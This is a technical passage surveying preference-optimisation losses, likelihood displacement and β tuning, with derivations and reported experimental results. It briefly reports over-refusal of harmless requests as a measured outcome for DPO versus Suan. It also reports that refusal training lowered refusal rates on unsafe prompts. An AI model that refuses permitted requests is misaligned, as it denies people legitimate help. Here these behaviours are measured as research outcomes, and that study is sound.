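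Cal-DPO combines DPO's loss, without its β, with two squared terms that anchor the chosen score at 1/(2β) and the rejected score at −1/(2β). A little algebra shows how much of this is pointwise:

$$\left(r_w - \tfrac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2 + \left(r_l + \tfrac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(r_w - r_l - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\right)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(r_w + r_l\right)^2$$

The first square on the right depends only on the gap. It is IPO's loss at half weight, with a target twice as large. The last square is the only term that is not pairwise, and it keeps the average of the two scores near zero.

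### Shifting both scores

A pairwise loss stays the same when both scores rise or fall by the same amount $c$, because

$$(r_w + c) - (r_l + c) = r_w - r_l$$

The derivatives show the same thing. If the loss is $\phi(r_w - r_l)$ for some function $\phi$, its derivatives with respect to $r_w$ and $r_l$ are $\phi'$ and $-\phi'$, which always sum to zero. Gorbatovski and colleagues extend this to prompts with many pairs, where the derivatives cancel pair by pair.

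A pointwise loss has the form $\psi_+(r_w) + \psi_-(r_l)$, and the sum of its derivatives, $\psi_+'(r_w) + \psi_-'(r_l)$, need not be zero. For ASFT the sum is $\sigma(r_w) + \sigma(r_l) - 1$, which is zero only if $r_w = -r_l$.

Suppose the chosen response scores 3 and the rejected response scores 2, with β = 1. The chosen response is ahead by 1, but both scores are positive. The derivatives of the loss with respect to the chosen and rejected scores are −0.27 and +0.27 for DPO, and −0.05 and +0.88 for ASFT. ASFT's derivatives sum to +0.83, so lowering both scores by the same small amount would reduce its loss. Subtracting 2.5 from both scores gives 0.5 and −0.5 and keeps the gap at 1. The table compares the losses before and after this shift, using β = 0.5 for Cal-DPO so that its targets are 1 and −1.

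| Method | Loss at scores 3 and 2 | Sum of derivatives at 3 and 2 | Loss at scores 0.5 and −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.31 | 0 | 0.31 |
| ASFT | 2.18 | +0.83 | 0.95 |
| NCA | 2.64 | +0.87 | 1.20 |
| APO-Zero | −0.07 | +0.06 | −0.24 |
| Cal-DPO | 13.31 | +10 | 0.81 |

All four losses with a zero point fall considerably even though the ordering does not improve. Gorbatovski and colleagues use this sensitivity to explain why pairwise methods did better in some of their experiments.

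The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt must add up to 1, so a model can't shift all their scores at once. Gorbatovski and colleagues therefore present the shift as hypothetical. But a model can shift the scores of the two recorded responses by taking probability from all the others or giving it to them.

The difference also depends on β. Multiplying the same scores by β = 0.01, as in a tempered version of ASFT, gives 0.03 and 0.02, where the logistic function is almost a straight line. Apart from a common factor, the derivatives are then −0.4925 and +0.505, which sum to only about +0.01. A pointwise loss is therefore hard to distinguish from a pairwise one when the scaled scores are close to zero.

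### An offset for each pair

Suppose one changes ASFT's loss so that it measures both scores from an adjustable offset $c$ and not from zero:

$$-\log\sigma(r_w - c) - \log\sigma(c - r_l)$$

For each pair, choose the $c$ that makes this as small as possible. Setting the derivative with respect to $c$ to zero gives $\sigma(r_w - c) + \sigma(r_l - c) = 1$, which holds only if the two shifted scores are opposites. The best offset is therefore the midpoint, $c = (r_w + r_l)/2$. It is a minimum because both terms are convex in $c$. At the midpoint, both logistic functions have the argument $(r_w - r_l)/2$, so the loss is

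$$-2\log\sigma\left(\frac{r_w - r_l}{2}\right)$$

This is DPO's pairwise loss with the gap halved and the result doubled. For scores of 3 and 2, the best offset is 2.5 and the loss is 0.95, the same value that ASFT reached after the shift. So a pointwise loss of this form differs from a pairwise one only in its fixed zero point.

For methods that use the log ratio, the offset makes up for β log Z(x), the part of the reward that DPO drops. Suppose the rewards are 5 and 4, and β log Z(x) is 2 at β = 1. The optimal policy then has scores of 3 and 2. Both are positive because both responses are better than what the reference policy usually writes, so the optimal policy makes both more probable.

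DPO's gradient for such a policy averages to zero if raters prefer the better response 73% of the time, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts for a gap of 1. A loss in ASFT's form with the log ratio as its score would sharply lower the probability of the rejected response. To avoid this, the loss would need an offset that depends on the prompt through Z(x), which takes too much computation to calculate. When each prompt has one pair, a free offset for each pair can absorb the missing term completely. ASFT's own log odds do not come from this derivation and have no Z(x), so their zero point is a convention.

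### KTO and BCO

A pointwise loss can also use unpaired responses, such as single answers that users marked with a thumbs up or down. Two methods from 2024 do this, and they set the zero point differently.

Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), by Ethayarajh and colleagues, takes its name from two psychologists who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. Its score $r$ is the log ratio to the reference policy. Apart from separate weights for good and bad examples, the loss is

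$$1 - \sigma\big(\beta(r - z_0)\big) \;\text{ for a good response,} \qquad 1 - \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r)\big) \;\text{ for a bad one}$$

The zero point $z_0$ is an estimate of the KL divergence between the policy and the reference, which is the average log ratio of the policy's own responses. Because sampling new responses would be slow, KTO pairs each prompt in a training batch with a response to another prompt, averages the log ratios, and replaces a negative average with zero. It uses the same $z_0$ for the whole batch. If $z_0$ is zero and the weights are equal, KTO's loss on a pair is APO-Zero's loss plus 1.

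Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO), by Jung and colleagues, uses cross-entropy. A good response has the loss $-\log\sigma(\beta r - \delta)$ and a bad one $-\log\sigma(\delta - \beta r)$. The zero point δ is the midpoint between the average implicit rewards of the good and bad responses, and BCO updates it as a running average during training.

BCO's δ is the midpoint from the derivation above, except that all the data share it. Consider two pairs at β = 1, one with chosen and rejected scores of 3 and 2 and the other with −1 and −2. The chosen scores average 1 and the rejected ones 0, so δ is 0.5 and the loss on each pair is 1.78. With its own midpoint, each pair would have a loss of 0.95. A shared δ corrects for a drift in all scores but not for differences between prompts.

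Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, interpret such losses as estimates of the statistical distance between the distributions of chosen and rejected responses. They match KTO to total variation and BCO to the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Their total-variation loss for two responses is half of APO-Zero's.

In this view, if a model could give every response any score, minimising cross-entropy would set each score to the log of the ratio of times the response was chosen to times it was rejected. A score of zero would mean that a response won half its comparisons, and a response that won three of four would score log 3, or 1.10. A language model's log ratios are more constrained because its probabilities must add up to 1. The optimal policy that Haldar and colleagues derive is therefore fixed only up to a normalising factor for each prompt, which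 has the same role as Z(x).

### ASFT's loss as an upper bound on ORPO's

ASFT and ORPO use the same score, so their preference terms allow a direct comparison of the two kinds of loss. Writing ORPO's term with probabilities gives

$$-\log\sigma(r_w - r_l) = -\log\frac{p_w(1 - p_l)}{p_w(1 - p_l) + p_l(1 - p_w)}$$

The numerator is what remains in ASFT's loss, since $-\log\big(p_w(1 - p_l)\big) = -\log p_w - \log(1 - p_l)$. Therefore

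$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ASFT}} + \log\big(p_w(1 - p_l) + p_l(1 - p_w)\big)$$

where both symbols stand for the preference terms alone. If one imagines two independent events with probabilities $p_w$ and $p_l$, the expression inside the last logarithm is the probability that exactly one of them happens. It can't exceed 1, so its logarithm is never positive, and ORPO's loss is never larger than ASFT's. Gorbatovski and colleagues state this for $p_w + p_l \leq 1$, but it holds for all values between 0 and 1.

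ASFT's loss is the negative log of the probability that the chosen response is good and the rejected one is bad. ORPO's loss uses the same probability, but conditional on exactly one of the two responses being good.

With $p_w = 0.4$ and $p_l = 0.2$, ASFT's loss is 1.139 and ORPO's is 0.318. With $p_w = 0.9$ and $p_l = 0.6$, which sum to more than 1, the losses are 1.022 and 0.154.

Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that minimising ASFT's loss automatically minimises ORPO's. This is true only in the limit, where an ASFT loss of zero would require ORPO's to be zero too. Before then, one loss can fall while the other rises. If training raises the chosen response's probability from 0.4 to 0.6 and the rejected response's from 0.2 to 0.4, ASFT's loss falls from 1.139 to 1.022, while ORPO's rises from 0.318 to 0.368. The chosen response's higher probability lowers ASFT's loss, but ORPO's depends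 on the ratio of the two responses' odds, which has fallen.

### How the chosen response becomes less probable

AlphaPO is meant to control likelihood displacement, which *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen responses while the loss goes down. The paper calls displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

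A single training step shows when this happens. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses with respect to the model's weights. DPO moves the weights a small distance in the direction $g_w - g_l$. To first order, and apart from a positive factor, the log-probabilities change by

$$\text{chosen:} \;\; \|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l \qquad\qquad \text{rejected:} \;\; g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2$$

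The gap grows by $\|g_w - g_l\|^2$, which is never negative. But the chosen response becomes less probable whenever $g_w \cdot g_l$ is larger than $\|g_w\|^2$, which happens when the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient is large enough. Lowering the rejected response's probability then reduces the chosen response's probability by more than the direct increase from its own gradient.

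Razin and colleagues found this even when they trained OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B with DPO on a single prompt with one-token responses. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. In every run, the probability of the chosen token dropped at some point by at least 0.21. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Results were similar with IPO and with models that had no prior SFT stage.

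This happens because of how a language model computes probabilities. The model turns the prompt into a vector $h$ and gives each token a score, or logit, equal to the inner product of $h$ with that token's vector. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. If two responses are one token each, the gap between their log-probabilities is the inner product of $h$ with the difference of the two token vectors, so training moves $h$ along that difference.

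For example, let the vectors be (1, 0) for "No", (2, 1) for "Never" and (−1, 0) for "Yes", with starting probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The difference between "No" and "Never" is (−1, −1). A step in that direction, of half that length, changes the logits by −0.5, −1.5 and +0.5. The new probabilities are 0.41 for "No", 0.03 for "Never" and 0.56 for "Yes". "No" is now 16 times as probable as "Never", up from 6 times, but the most likely answer is now "Yes". Subtracting the two vectors removes the meaning that "No" and "Never" share, and the remaining vector points towards "Yes".

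For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the model's hidden vectors over the tokens of the chosen response, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected one. The score is $H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$, which has the same form as the condition on the gradients.

To test it, they ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by this score and trained models on subsets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The log-probability of the chosen responses rose on subsets with low scores. On subsets with higher scores it fell, and the fall grew with the score. Two other measures, including the number of edits between the two responses, did not predict the fall. Pairwise training therefore doesn't always cause displacement, which depends largely on the combination of pairs and model.

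The result also qualifies an earlier explanation. According to *MaPPO*, a 2025 paper on preference training with prior knowledge, Rafailov and colleagues argued in later work that DPO inevitably lowers the likelihood of chosen responses. The argument uses the fact that the log ratio, averaged over responses from the reference policy, equals minus a KL divergence and so can't be positive. After SFT on the chosen responses, the reference produces similar text, so the average score of the chosen responses should fall too. This holds only to the extent that the chosen responses resemble samples from the reference.

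The consequences can be serious in safety training. Razin and colleagues had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct generate two answers to each unsafe prompt in a set, then used DPO to teach the models to prefer refusals. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were already refusals, so the pairs were very similar. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on held-out prompts. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores prevented the drop. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented it, but raised refusal rates less than filtering.

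The models were small, and few developers would train on so many near-identical pairs without a check. Razin and colleagues themselves suspect that displacement is often benign in general instruction tuning, where DPO has worked well.

### The effect of pushing down an unlikely response

Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, offer another explanation for the fall, which they call the squeezing effect. They study how one training step on a prompt $x$ changes the model's predictions for any prompt $x'$. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) restates their result for a single token:

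$$\Delta \log\pi(\cdot \mid x') \approx -\eta\, \mathcal{A}(x')\, \mathcal{K}(x', x)\, \mathcal{G}(x, y)$$

Here η is the learning rate and $\mathcal{G}$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits. The matrix $\mathcal{K}$ measures how similarly the network processes the two prompts, and $\mathcal{A}$ converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities.

The squeezing comes from the softmax function. Lowering the log-probability of one token reduces its logit and raises each other token's logit in proportion to its own current probability, so the most probable of the other tokens gains most. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, and a step of size 1 pushes down the last one. The new values are 0.71, 0.21, 0.07 and 0.01. The top token gains 0.11 while the rejected one loses only 0.04, and the middle two become less probable even though the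 loss didn't involve them. If the same step pushes down the token at 0.60 instead, all three others gain.

DPO also pushes the chosen response up. If both responses were single tokens after the same prompt and the logits could move freely, the side effects of the two pushes would cancel exactly. In longer responses, the pushes occur after different preceding words, so their side effects don't cancel.

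The effect is strongest late in training, when the rejected response has become very improbable, according to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025). DPO's gradient shrinks as the gap grows, but *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images and text, finds that it often doesn't shrink enough on rejected responses that are already unlikely under the model. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes the effect to directions in which the loss curves sharply, and proposes an optimiser that favours flatter regions.

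An analysis of single steps may not explain a whole training run. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, split DPO's gradient into the part that raises chosen responses and the part that lowers rejected ones. Using Pythia-2.8B and UltraFeedback, they measured at intervals during training whether each part moved the model towards the answers it gave at the end. On new prompts from the same dataset, most of this movement came from the push on chosen responses, and the push against rejected ones had no clear effect. On prompts from a different dataset, the push against rejected responses at first moved the model away from its final answers and later towards them. A test with Qwen3-1.7B showed a similar late change. Squeezing may therefore matter mainly late in training and on prompts unlike the training data, although two small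 models are thin evidence.

### Whether an anchor prevents the fall

Chen and colleagues, who introduced NCA in 2024, attribute the falling likelihood to DPO's focus on relative likelihood. They claim that NCA prevents the fall because it adjusts each response's absolute likelihood. The derivatives support a weaker version of this claim.

Suppose a loss pushes the chosen response up with strength $a$ and the rejected one down with strength $b$. The log-probability of the chosen response then changes in proportion to $a\|g_w\|^2 - b\, g_w \cdot g_l$. DPO always has $a = b$. At β = 1, NCA also starts with equal strengths, 0.25 each, so its first step lowers the chosen response's log-probability on the same pairs as DPO's first step does.

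The difference appears after both scores have fallen, for example to −1 for the chosen response and −2 for the rejected one. DPO then pushes with a strength of 0.27 on each side. NCA pushes the chosen response up with 0.60 and the rejected one down with only 0.06, so it soon reverses the fall unless the gradients are extremely unfavourable. APO-Zero pushes the chosen response up with 0.20 and the rejected one down with 0.10, and its upward push nearly vanishes by a chosen score of −5. A fixed zero point can therefore limit the fall, but how well depends on the shape of the loss. Razin and colleagues left open whether KTO and ORPO suffer from displacement.

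A loss can also keep its pairwise term and add a separate anchor, as Cal-DPO does. Cherednichenko and Klypa's method, Suan, adds this term for each of the two responses:

$$\log\cosh\left(\frac{1}{2}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)$$

It is zero when the response is as probable as under the reference and grows as the response becomes more or less probable than that, but its gradient stays bounded, so it can't overwhelm the preference term. When Cherednichenko and Klypa trained Gemma-2 on safety data, the likelihood of the chosen responses fell markedly with DPO and with SafeDPO, a variant for safety training, while Suan largely avoided the fall. Across several model families, Suan also refused fewer harmless requests than DPO and gave more helpful answers. But they tuned Suan's settings and left the other methods at their published defaults, so the comparison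 is better evidence about likelihood than about which loss trains the better model.

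## The parameter that sets preference strength

β determines how far apart the chosen and rejected scores must be before training largely stops separating them. The best β varies by several orders of magnitude across methods and tasks, so comparing methods at the same β can favour one by accident.

### β, λ and γ

People easily confuse β with two other parameters, the loss weight λ and SimPO's margin γ. With all three in one formula, the loss on a pair would be

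$$-\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \;-\; \lambda \log\sigma\big(\beta (r_w - r_l) - \gamma\big)$$

None of the eight methods uses all three. The original ORPO has only λ, which amounts to β = 1 and γ = 0. SimPO has β and γ but no SFT term, and DPO has only β.

Write Δ for the gap $r_w - r_l$. The preference term then pushes the two scores apart with strength

$$\lambda\,\beta\,\sigma(\gamma - \beta\Delta)$$

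λ multiplies this push by the same factor for every pair, so it only sets the balance between preference learning and SFT. β also multiplies the push, but in addition it determines how quickly the push fades as the gap grows. γ moves the point at which it fades: the push has half its maximum strength at a gap of γ/β.

Gorbatovski and colleagues warn that some software calls λ "beta". The mix-up is hard to spot because the two parameters take similar values. Hong and colleagues trained ORPO with λ = 0.25 on Phi-2, 0.2 on Llama 2 7B and 0.1 on Mistral 7B, while *β-DPO* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) gives 0.1 as the typical β for DPO. But the parameters have different effects. At a gap of 0, the push is 0.05 both with λ = 0.1 and β = 1 and with λ = 1 and β = 0.1. At a gap of 3, it is 0.005 with the first pair of settings and 0.043 with the second.

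For SimPO, the ratio γ/β is easier to interpret than γ itself, because it is a gap in average log-likelihood per token between the chosen and rejected responses. Meng and colleagues recommended a ratio of 0.5, at which the chosen response's typical token probability is e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 times the rejected one's. β determines how abruptly the loss's push to widen the gap weakens as the gap passes γ/β. At β = 1 and γ = 0.5, the push falls from 62% of its maximum at a gap of 0 to 12% at a gap of 2.5. At β = 20 and γ = 16, it falls from 88% to 12% between gaps of 0.7 and 0.9.

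### The gap at which the push fades

In DPO, β comes from the KL penalty. Under the optimal policy, the log ratios of the preferred and rejected responses differ by $(r^*_w - r^*_l)/\beta$, where $r^*$ is the hidden reward. If raters prefer one response 73% of the time, the reward gap is 1, and the gap between log ratios should be 10 at β = 0.1 and 333 at β = 0.003. A smaller β therefore moves the policy further from the reference for the same preference.

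*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a second interpretation, in which DPO trains a classifier to predict which response won and β is its inverse temperature, so a high β turns a small gap into a confident prediction. Much of the literature calls β a temperature, although a larger β corresponds to a lower temperature.

This second reading is often more useful, because most datasets have only one judgment per pair. Such data don't show that raters would have disagreed 27% of the time, so the push on a pair shrinks but never reaches zero. It falls to 24% of its initial strength at βΔ = 2, which means a gap Δ of 20 at β = 0.1 and about 670 at β = 0.003. The table gives DPO's push as a percentage of its strength at the start of training.

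| β | Gap of 5 | Gap of 20 | Gap of 100 | Gap of 667 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 76% | 24% | 0.01% | practically 0 |
| 0.01 | 98% | 90% | 54% | 0.3% |
| 0.003 | 99% | 97% | 85% | 24% |

Suppose that both responses have 300 tokens and that training spreads the gap evenly over all 600. For a gap of 20, each token of the chosen response must become about 3% more probable than under the reference, and each token of the rejected one about 3% less probable. For a gap of 667, each chosen token must become about three times as probable and each rejected token about a third as probable, an enormous change to a language model. At β = 0.003, the DPO gradient therefore remains substantial for nearly every pair throughout training. The loss also barely changes, falling only from 0.69 at the start to 0.66 at a gap of 20. At β = 0.1, the same gap gives a loss of 0.13, so loss values from runs with different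 β are not comparable.

At β = 0.001, IPO's target gap of 1/(2β) is 500. IPO's push falls linearly to zero at the target, so at a gap of 20 it still has 96% of its starting strength. IPO at β = 0.001 and DPO at β = 0.003 treat a pair with that gap almost identically.

SimPO, ORPO and ASFT use length-normalised scores, so their gaps are much smaller and their β must be larger to have the same effect. For responses of equal length, dividing SimPO's β by the number of tokens gives the equivalent β for log-probabilities that are not length-normalised. With 300 tokens, a SimPO β of 1 is equivalent to a β of 0.0033.

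### Tempered ORPO and ASFT

Gorbatovski and colleagues added β to ORPO and ASFT by multiplying the log odds inside the preference terms:

$$\mathcal{L}^{\beta}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log\sigma(\beta r_w - \beta r_l) \qquad\quad \mathcal{L}^{\beta}_{\text{ASFT}} = -\log\sigma(\beta r_w) - \log\sigma(-\beta r_l)$$

At β = 1 these are the original terms. The gradients follow from the chain rule, since the derivative of $-\log\sigma(z)$ is $-\sigma(-z)$:

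$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}^{\beta}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta(r_w - r_l)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta r_w - \nabla_\theta r_l\big)$$

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}^{\beta}_{\text{ASFT}} = -\beta\,\big[\sigma(-\beta r_w)\,\nabla_\theta r_w - \sigma(\beta r_l)\,\nabla_\theta r_l\big]$$

Gorbatovski and colleagues print a plus sign before the last term of the ASFT gradient. This must be a mistake, because a plus sign would make training raise the rejected response's score.

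Each gradient has a leading factor β and a sigmoid factor that shrinks as the model improves. ORPO uses one sigmoid for both responses, while ASFT uses one for each. The gradient of the log odds is $(\nabla_\theta \log p)/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the length-normalised probability of a response. In ASFT at β = 1, the sigmoid factor for the chosen response is $1 - p_w$, which cancels the denominator, so the update always raises $\log p_w$ with a weight of 1. It lowers $\log p_l$, the log probability of the rejected response, with a weight of $p_l/(1 - p_l)$.

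For a chosen response with $p_w = 0.3$ and a rejected one with $p_l = 0.1$, untempered ASFT pushes the chosen response up with strength 1 and the rejected one down with strength 0.11, so it does little more than SFT on the chosen response. At β = 0.1, the strengths are 0.74 and 0.49, ignoring the leading factor. Tempering therefore makes ASFT learn much more from rejected responses that are already fairly unlikely.

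### Very small and very large β

As β approaches zero, the logistic function becomes a straight line around its midpoint, and the loss on a pair becomes

$$-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta) \approx \log 2 - \frac{\beta\Delta}{2}$$

Every pair then has equal weight in training, even if the model already orders it correctly or the pair is mislabelled. The loss does not limit how large the gaps grow.

When β is this small, ASFT's loss and the other pointwise losses are almost indistinguishable from pairwise ones. NCA and APO-Zero become a constant minus $\beta(r_w - r_l)/4$. Cal-DPO also behaves like a pairwise loss, but for a different reason. A small β puts its targets so far from the current scores that the scores hardly affect the gradient.

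At the other extreme, dividing the loss by β shows what remains when β is very large:

$$-\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sigma(\beta\Delta) \;\longrightarrow\; \max(0, -\Delta)$$

When β is very large, the loss changes the policy only on pairs ranked in the wrong order. In DPO, every pair's reward gap is zero at the start of training, so a tiny improvement is enough to stop the updates from that pair, and the policy stays near the reference. This is consistent with β's role as a KL coefficient.

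A large β does not have this effect with a reference-free score, because the gaps are not zero at the start and pairs in the wrong order get full-strength updates until the order changes. In the running example, the gap in log odds is still −0.64 partway through training. Gorbatovski and colleagues likewise observe that, at high β, methods based on log odds do not start from a KL divergence near zero.

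### β under the Adam optimiser

With plain gradient descent, a small β would slow learning, because the whole gradient has β as a factor. This does not necessarily hold for Adam, which Gorbatovski and colleagues used. Most people who train language models use Adam or a close variant.

For each weight, Adam keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient and a running average $v$ of its square, and moves the weight by

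$$-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}}$$

where η is the learning rate. (Adam's own two settings, usually written β₁ and β₂, have nothing to do with preference strength.) Multiplying every gradient by 0.003 multiplies both $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ by 0.003, so the step stays the same. The leading factor β therefore largely cancels.

The sigmoid factor doesn't cancel, because it differs between pairs. Suppose a batch contains one pair with a gap of 0 and another with a gap of 40. At β = 0.1, DPO weights the first pair 28 times as heavily as the second. At β = 0.003, the ratio is 1.06. With Adam, β therefore mainly determines how much training concentrates on pairs the model has not yet separated. If the gradients shrink on all pairs together, Adam partly compensates by scaling the steps back up.

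The cancellation does not hold in a one-stage loss, where the SFT gradient does not contain β and changing β also shifts the balance between the two terms. Capping the gradient's norm can also prevent the cancellation. Gorbatovski and colleagues capped the norm at 2 before each update. IPO's push starts at 1/β, which is 1,000 at β = 0.001, so IPO probably hit this cap often.

### The effect of tuning β

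Gorbatovski and colleagues measured how much tempering helps by comparing each method's best run at β = 1 with its best run over all values of β.

| Setup and measure | Gain for ORPO | Gain for ASFT |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, Reddit summaries, win rate | +7.0 points | +43.4 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, UltraFeedback, length-controlled win rate | +3.46 points | +8.27 points |

ASFT's gains agree with the gradient calculation. Tuned ASFT won 87.2% of the summary comparisons, so at β = 1 it must have won about 44%, not far above the SFT model's 35.6%. On the 8B model, the corresponding figures are about 12.6% at β = 1 and 10.3% for SFT alone. On summaries, ASFT did best at β = 0.001, where the loss is practically linear in the gap and its zero point no longer matters.

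ORPO's gain on the 8B model is less certain. Its best run reached 28.25%, but its top three settings averaged 25.67%, so the second and third best averaged 24.4%, slightly below the 24.8% implied for β = 1. The gain thus depends on one combination of β and learning rate. By contrast, ASFT's top three settings averaged 20.3%, close to its best result of 20.8%.

The next table lists the best β that the team found for each method in each setup (UF is the UltraFeedback one).

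| Method | Summaries, Llama 3B | UF, Llama 3B | UF, Llama 8B | UF, Mistral 7B | Maths, Qwen 7B | Maths, Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| IPO | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| SimPO | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| ORPO | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| ASFT | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| APO-Zero | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0005 |
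| NCA | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 0.0003 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Cal-DPO | 0.00003 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.0005 | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |

The values range from 0.00001 to 20, a factor of two million. For DPO alone, they differ by a factor of 33, and the typical value of 0.1 was best in only one of the six setups. On the 8B model the best value was 0.003, so a paper that compares a new method with DPO at 0.1 may be using a poorly tuned baseline.

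Much of the difference between the best values for DPO and SimPO comes from their different scales. If responses to UltraFeedback prompts have roughly 300 tokens, SimPO's best value of 1 on the 8B model corresponds to 0.0033 on DPO's scale, almost exactly DPO's best value. For mathematical solutions of the same length, SimPO's 20 corresponds to 0.067, between DPO's 0.1 and 0.05. The lengths are rough guesses, but they explain a difference of more than two orders of magnitude.

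Differences in the units of the scores can't explain ORPO's best β values in mathematics. ORPO and SimPO score responses similarly, yet on Qwen 7B the best β was 0.001 for ORPO and 20 for SimPO. At these values, ORPO pushed all pairs about equally, whereas SimPO stopped pushing each pair once it reached a sharp threshold. Their average scores on the six problem sets were still close, at 29.7% for ORPO and 28.9% for SimPO. Treating the pairs differently can therefore lead to similar results, and the best β in a grid search is not necessarily a sharp optimum.

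Several pointwise methods did best at values of β where their losses are almost linear. Cal-DPO's β of 0.00003 on summaries sets targets of +16,667 and −16,667 for the two log ratios, which no short summary will reach in training. With NCA's β of 0.0003 on the 8B model, a log ratio must exceed about 3,000 before βr reaches 1.

Some of the best values were the largest or smallest that the team tried, so better settings may exist outside the tested range. SimPO's 20 was the largest value tried in mathematics, while Cal-DPO's 0.00001 and NCA's 0.0001 on the 14B model were the smallest. For SimPO on the 8B model, the team also used a single learning rate and kept γ/β at 0.5.

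### Learning rate and distance from the reference

A high learning rate and a small β both let the policy move further in a fixed number of steps. The high learning rate makes each step larger, while the small β delays the point where the gradient fades. Gorbatovski and colleagues therefore plotted each run's length-controlled win rate against the ratio of learning rate to β. Each method's curve had a similar shape on the 3B and 8B Llama models, with small shifts along the ratio axis. DPO's best settings had ratios of 1 × 10⁻⁴ on the 3B model and 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ on the 8B model, while ORPO's had ratios of 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ on the 3B model and 1 × 10⁻⁶ on the 8B model.

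Someone could use this to narrow the search on a larger model after tuning on a small one. However, the learning rates in the grid differ by at most a factor of 3.3, while DPO's values of β differ by a factor of 100. The plot therefore mostly shows the effect of β, and does not establish that doubling both settings would leave the result unchanged.

Methods with a reference policy were generally more stable over the range of ratios. Reference-free methods lost quality more easily at bad settings, but their best results were no worse than those of methods with a reference policy.

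Gorbatovski and colleagues also measured how far each model had moved from the reference. For every β, they kept the learning rate with the best result, estimated the KL divergence on validation prompts, and drew a Pareto front of the runs for which no other run had both a higher win rate and a lower divergence. On the 8B model, the pairwise methods reached higher win rates than the pointwise ones, though the confidence intervals overlapped. On the 3B model and on summaries, the fronts didn't separate clearly.

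A policy has to move to improve, so a larger divergence is not harmful in itself. But Lee and colleagues cite later work by Rafailov and others, who found that quality first rises with divergence and then falls for every direct alignment method they studied. A model trained with too small a β can diverge past the point where quality peaks.

### Varying β during training

A single β applies equally to all pairs, even though some contain two good answers and others contain a good answer and a useless one. Wu and colleagues tested whether this matters by training Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on Anthropic's HH dataset, which has about 170,000 dialogues with human judgments. They used the original data as the "low gap" version and made a "high gap" version by replacing each rejected response with one generated by a small SFT model.

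GPT-4 then compared the trained models' answers with the dataset's chosen responses. On low-gap data, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the 1.4B model's win rate from 42% to 33%. On high-gap data, a larger β tended to help. Wu and colleagues infer that low-gap pairs are informative and should get strong updates, while a small β on high-gap pairs leads to overfitting.

Their method, β-DPO, sets a new β for each training batch:

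$$\beta_{\text{batch}} = \big[1 + \alpha\,(\bar{M} - M_0)\big]\,\beta_0$$

$\bar{M}$ is the batch's average gap in implicit reward, computed with the starting value β₀, and $M_0$ is a running average of earlier batches. The factor α, between 0 and 1, controls the size of the adjustment. With β₀ = 0.1, α = 0.5 and $M_0$ = 1, a batch with an average gap of 1.6 gets a β of 0.13. The method also randomly drops 20% of each batch, mostly pairs whose gap is far from the running average.

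On the HH data with the 2.8B model, DPO's win rate was 51.5%. Varying β alone raised it to 55.2%, filtering alone raised it to 53.4%, and doing both raised it to 57.1%. Using the same formula to set β separately for each pair worked badly. On a mixture with 40% high-gap pairs, the win rate was 29.2% for DPO, 34.9% for the batch rule and 16.8% for the per-pair rule. Wu and colleagues attribute the per-pair rule's low win rate to outliers, which received extreme values of β.

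Lee and colleagues nonetheless vary β for each pair in their method, ε-DPO. It estimates whether a slightly different β would separate the pair better. Training a model at every β would be far too expensive, but the formula for DPO's optimal policy offers a shortcut. Dividing β by a number κ multiplies the reward term $r/\beta$ by κ, so

$$\log \pi^*_{\beta/\kappa} = \kappa \log \pi^*_{\beta} + (1 - \kappa)\log \pi_{\text{ref}} + \text{constant}$$

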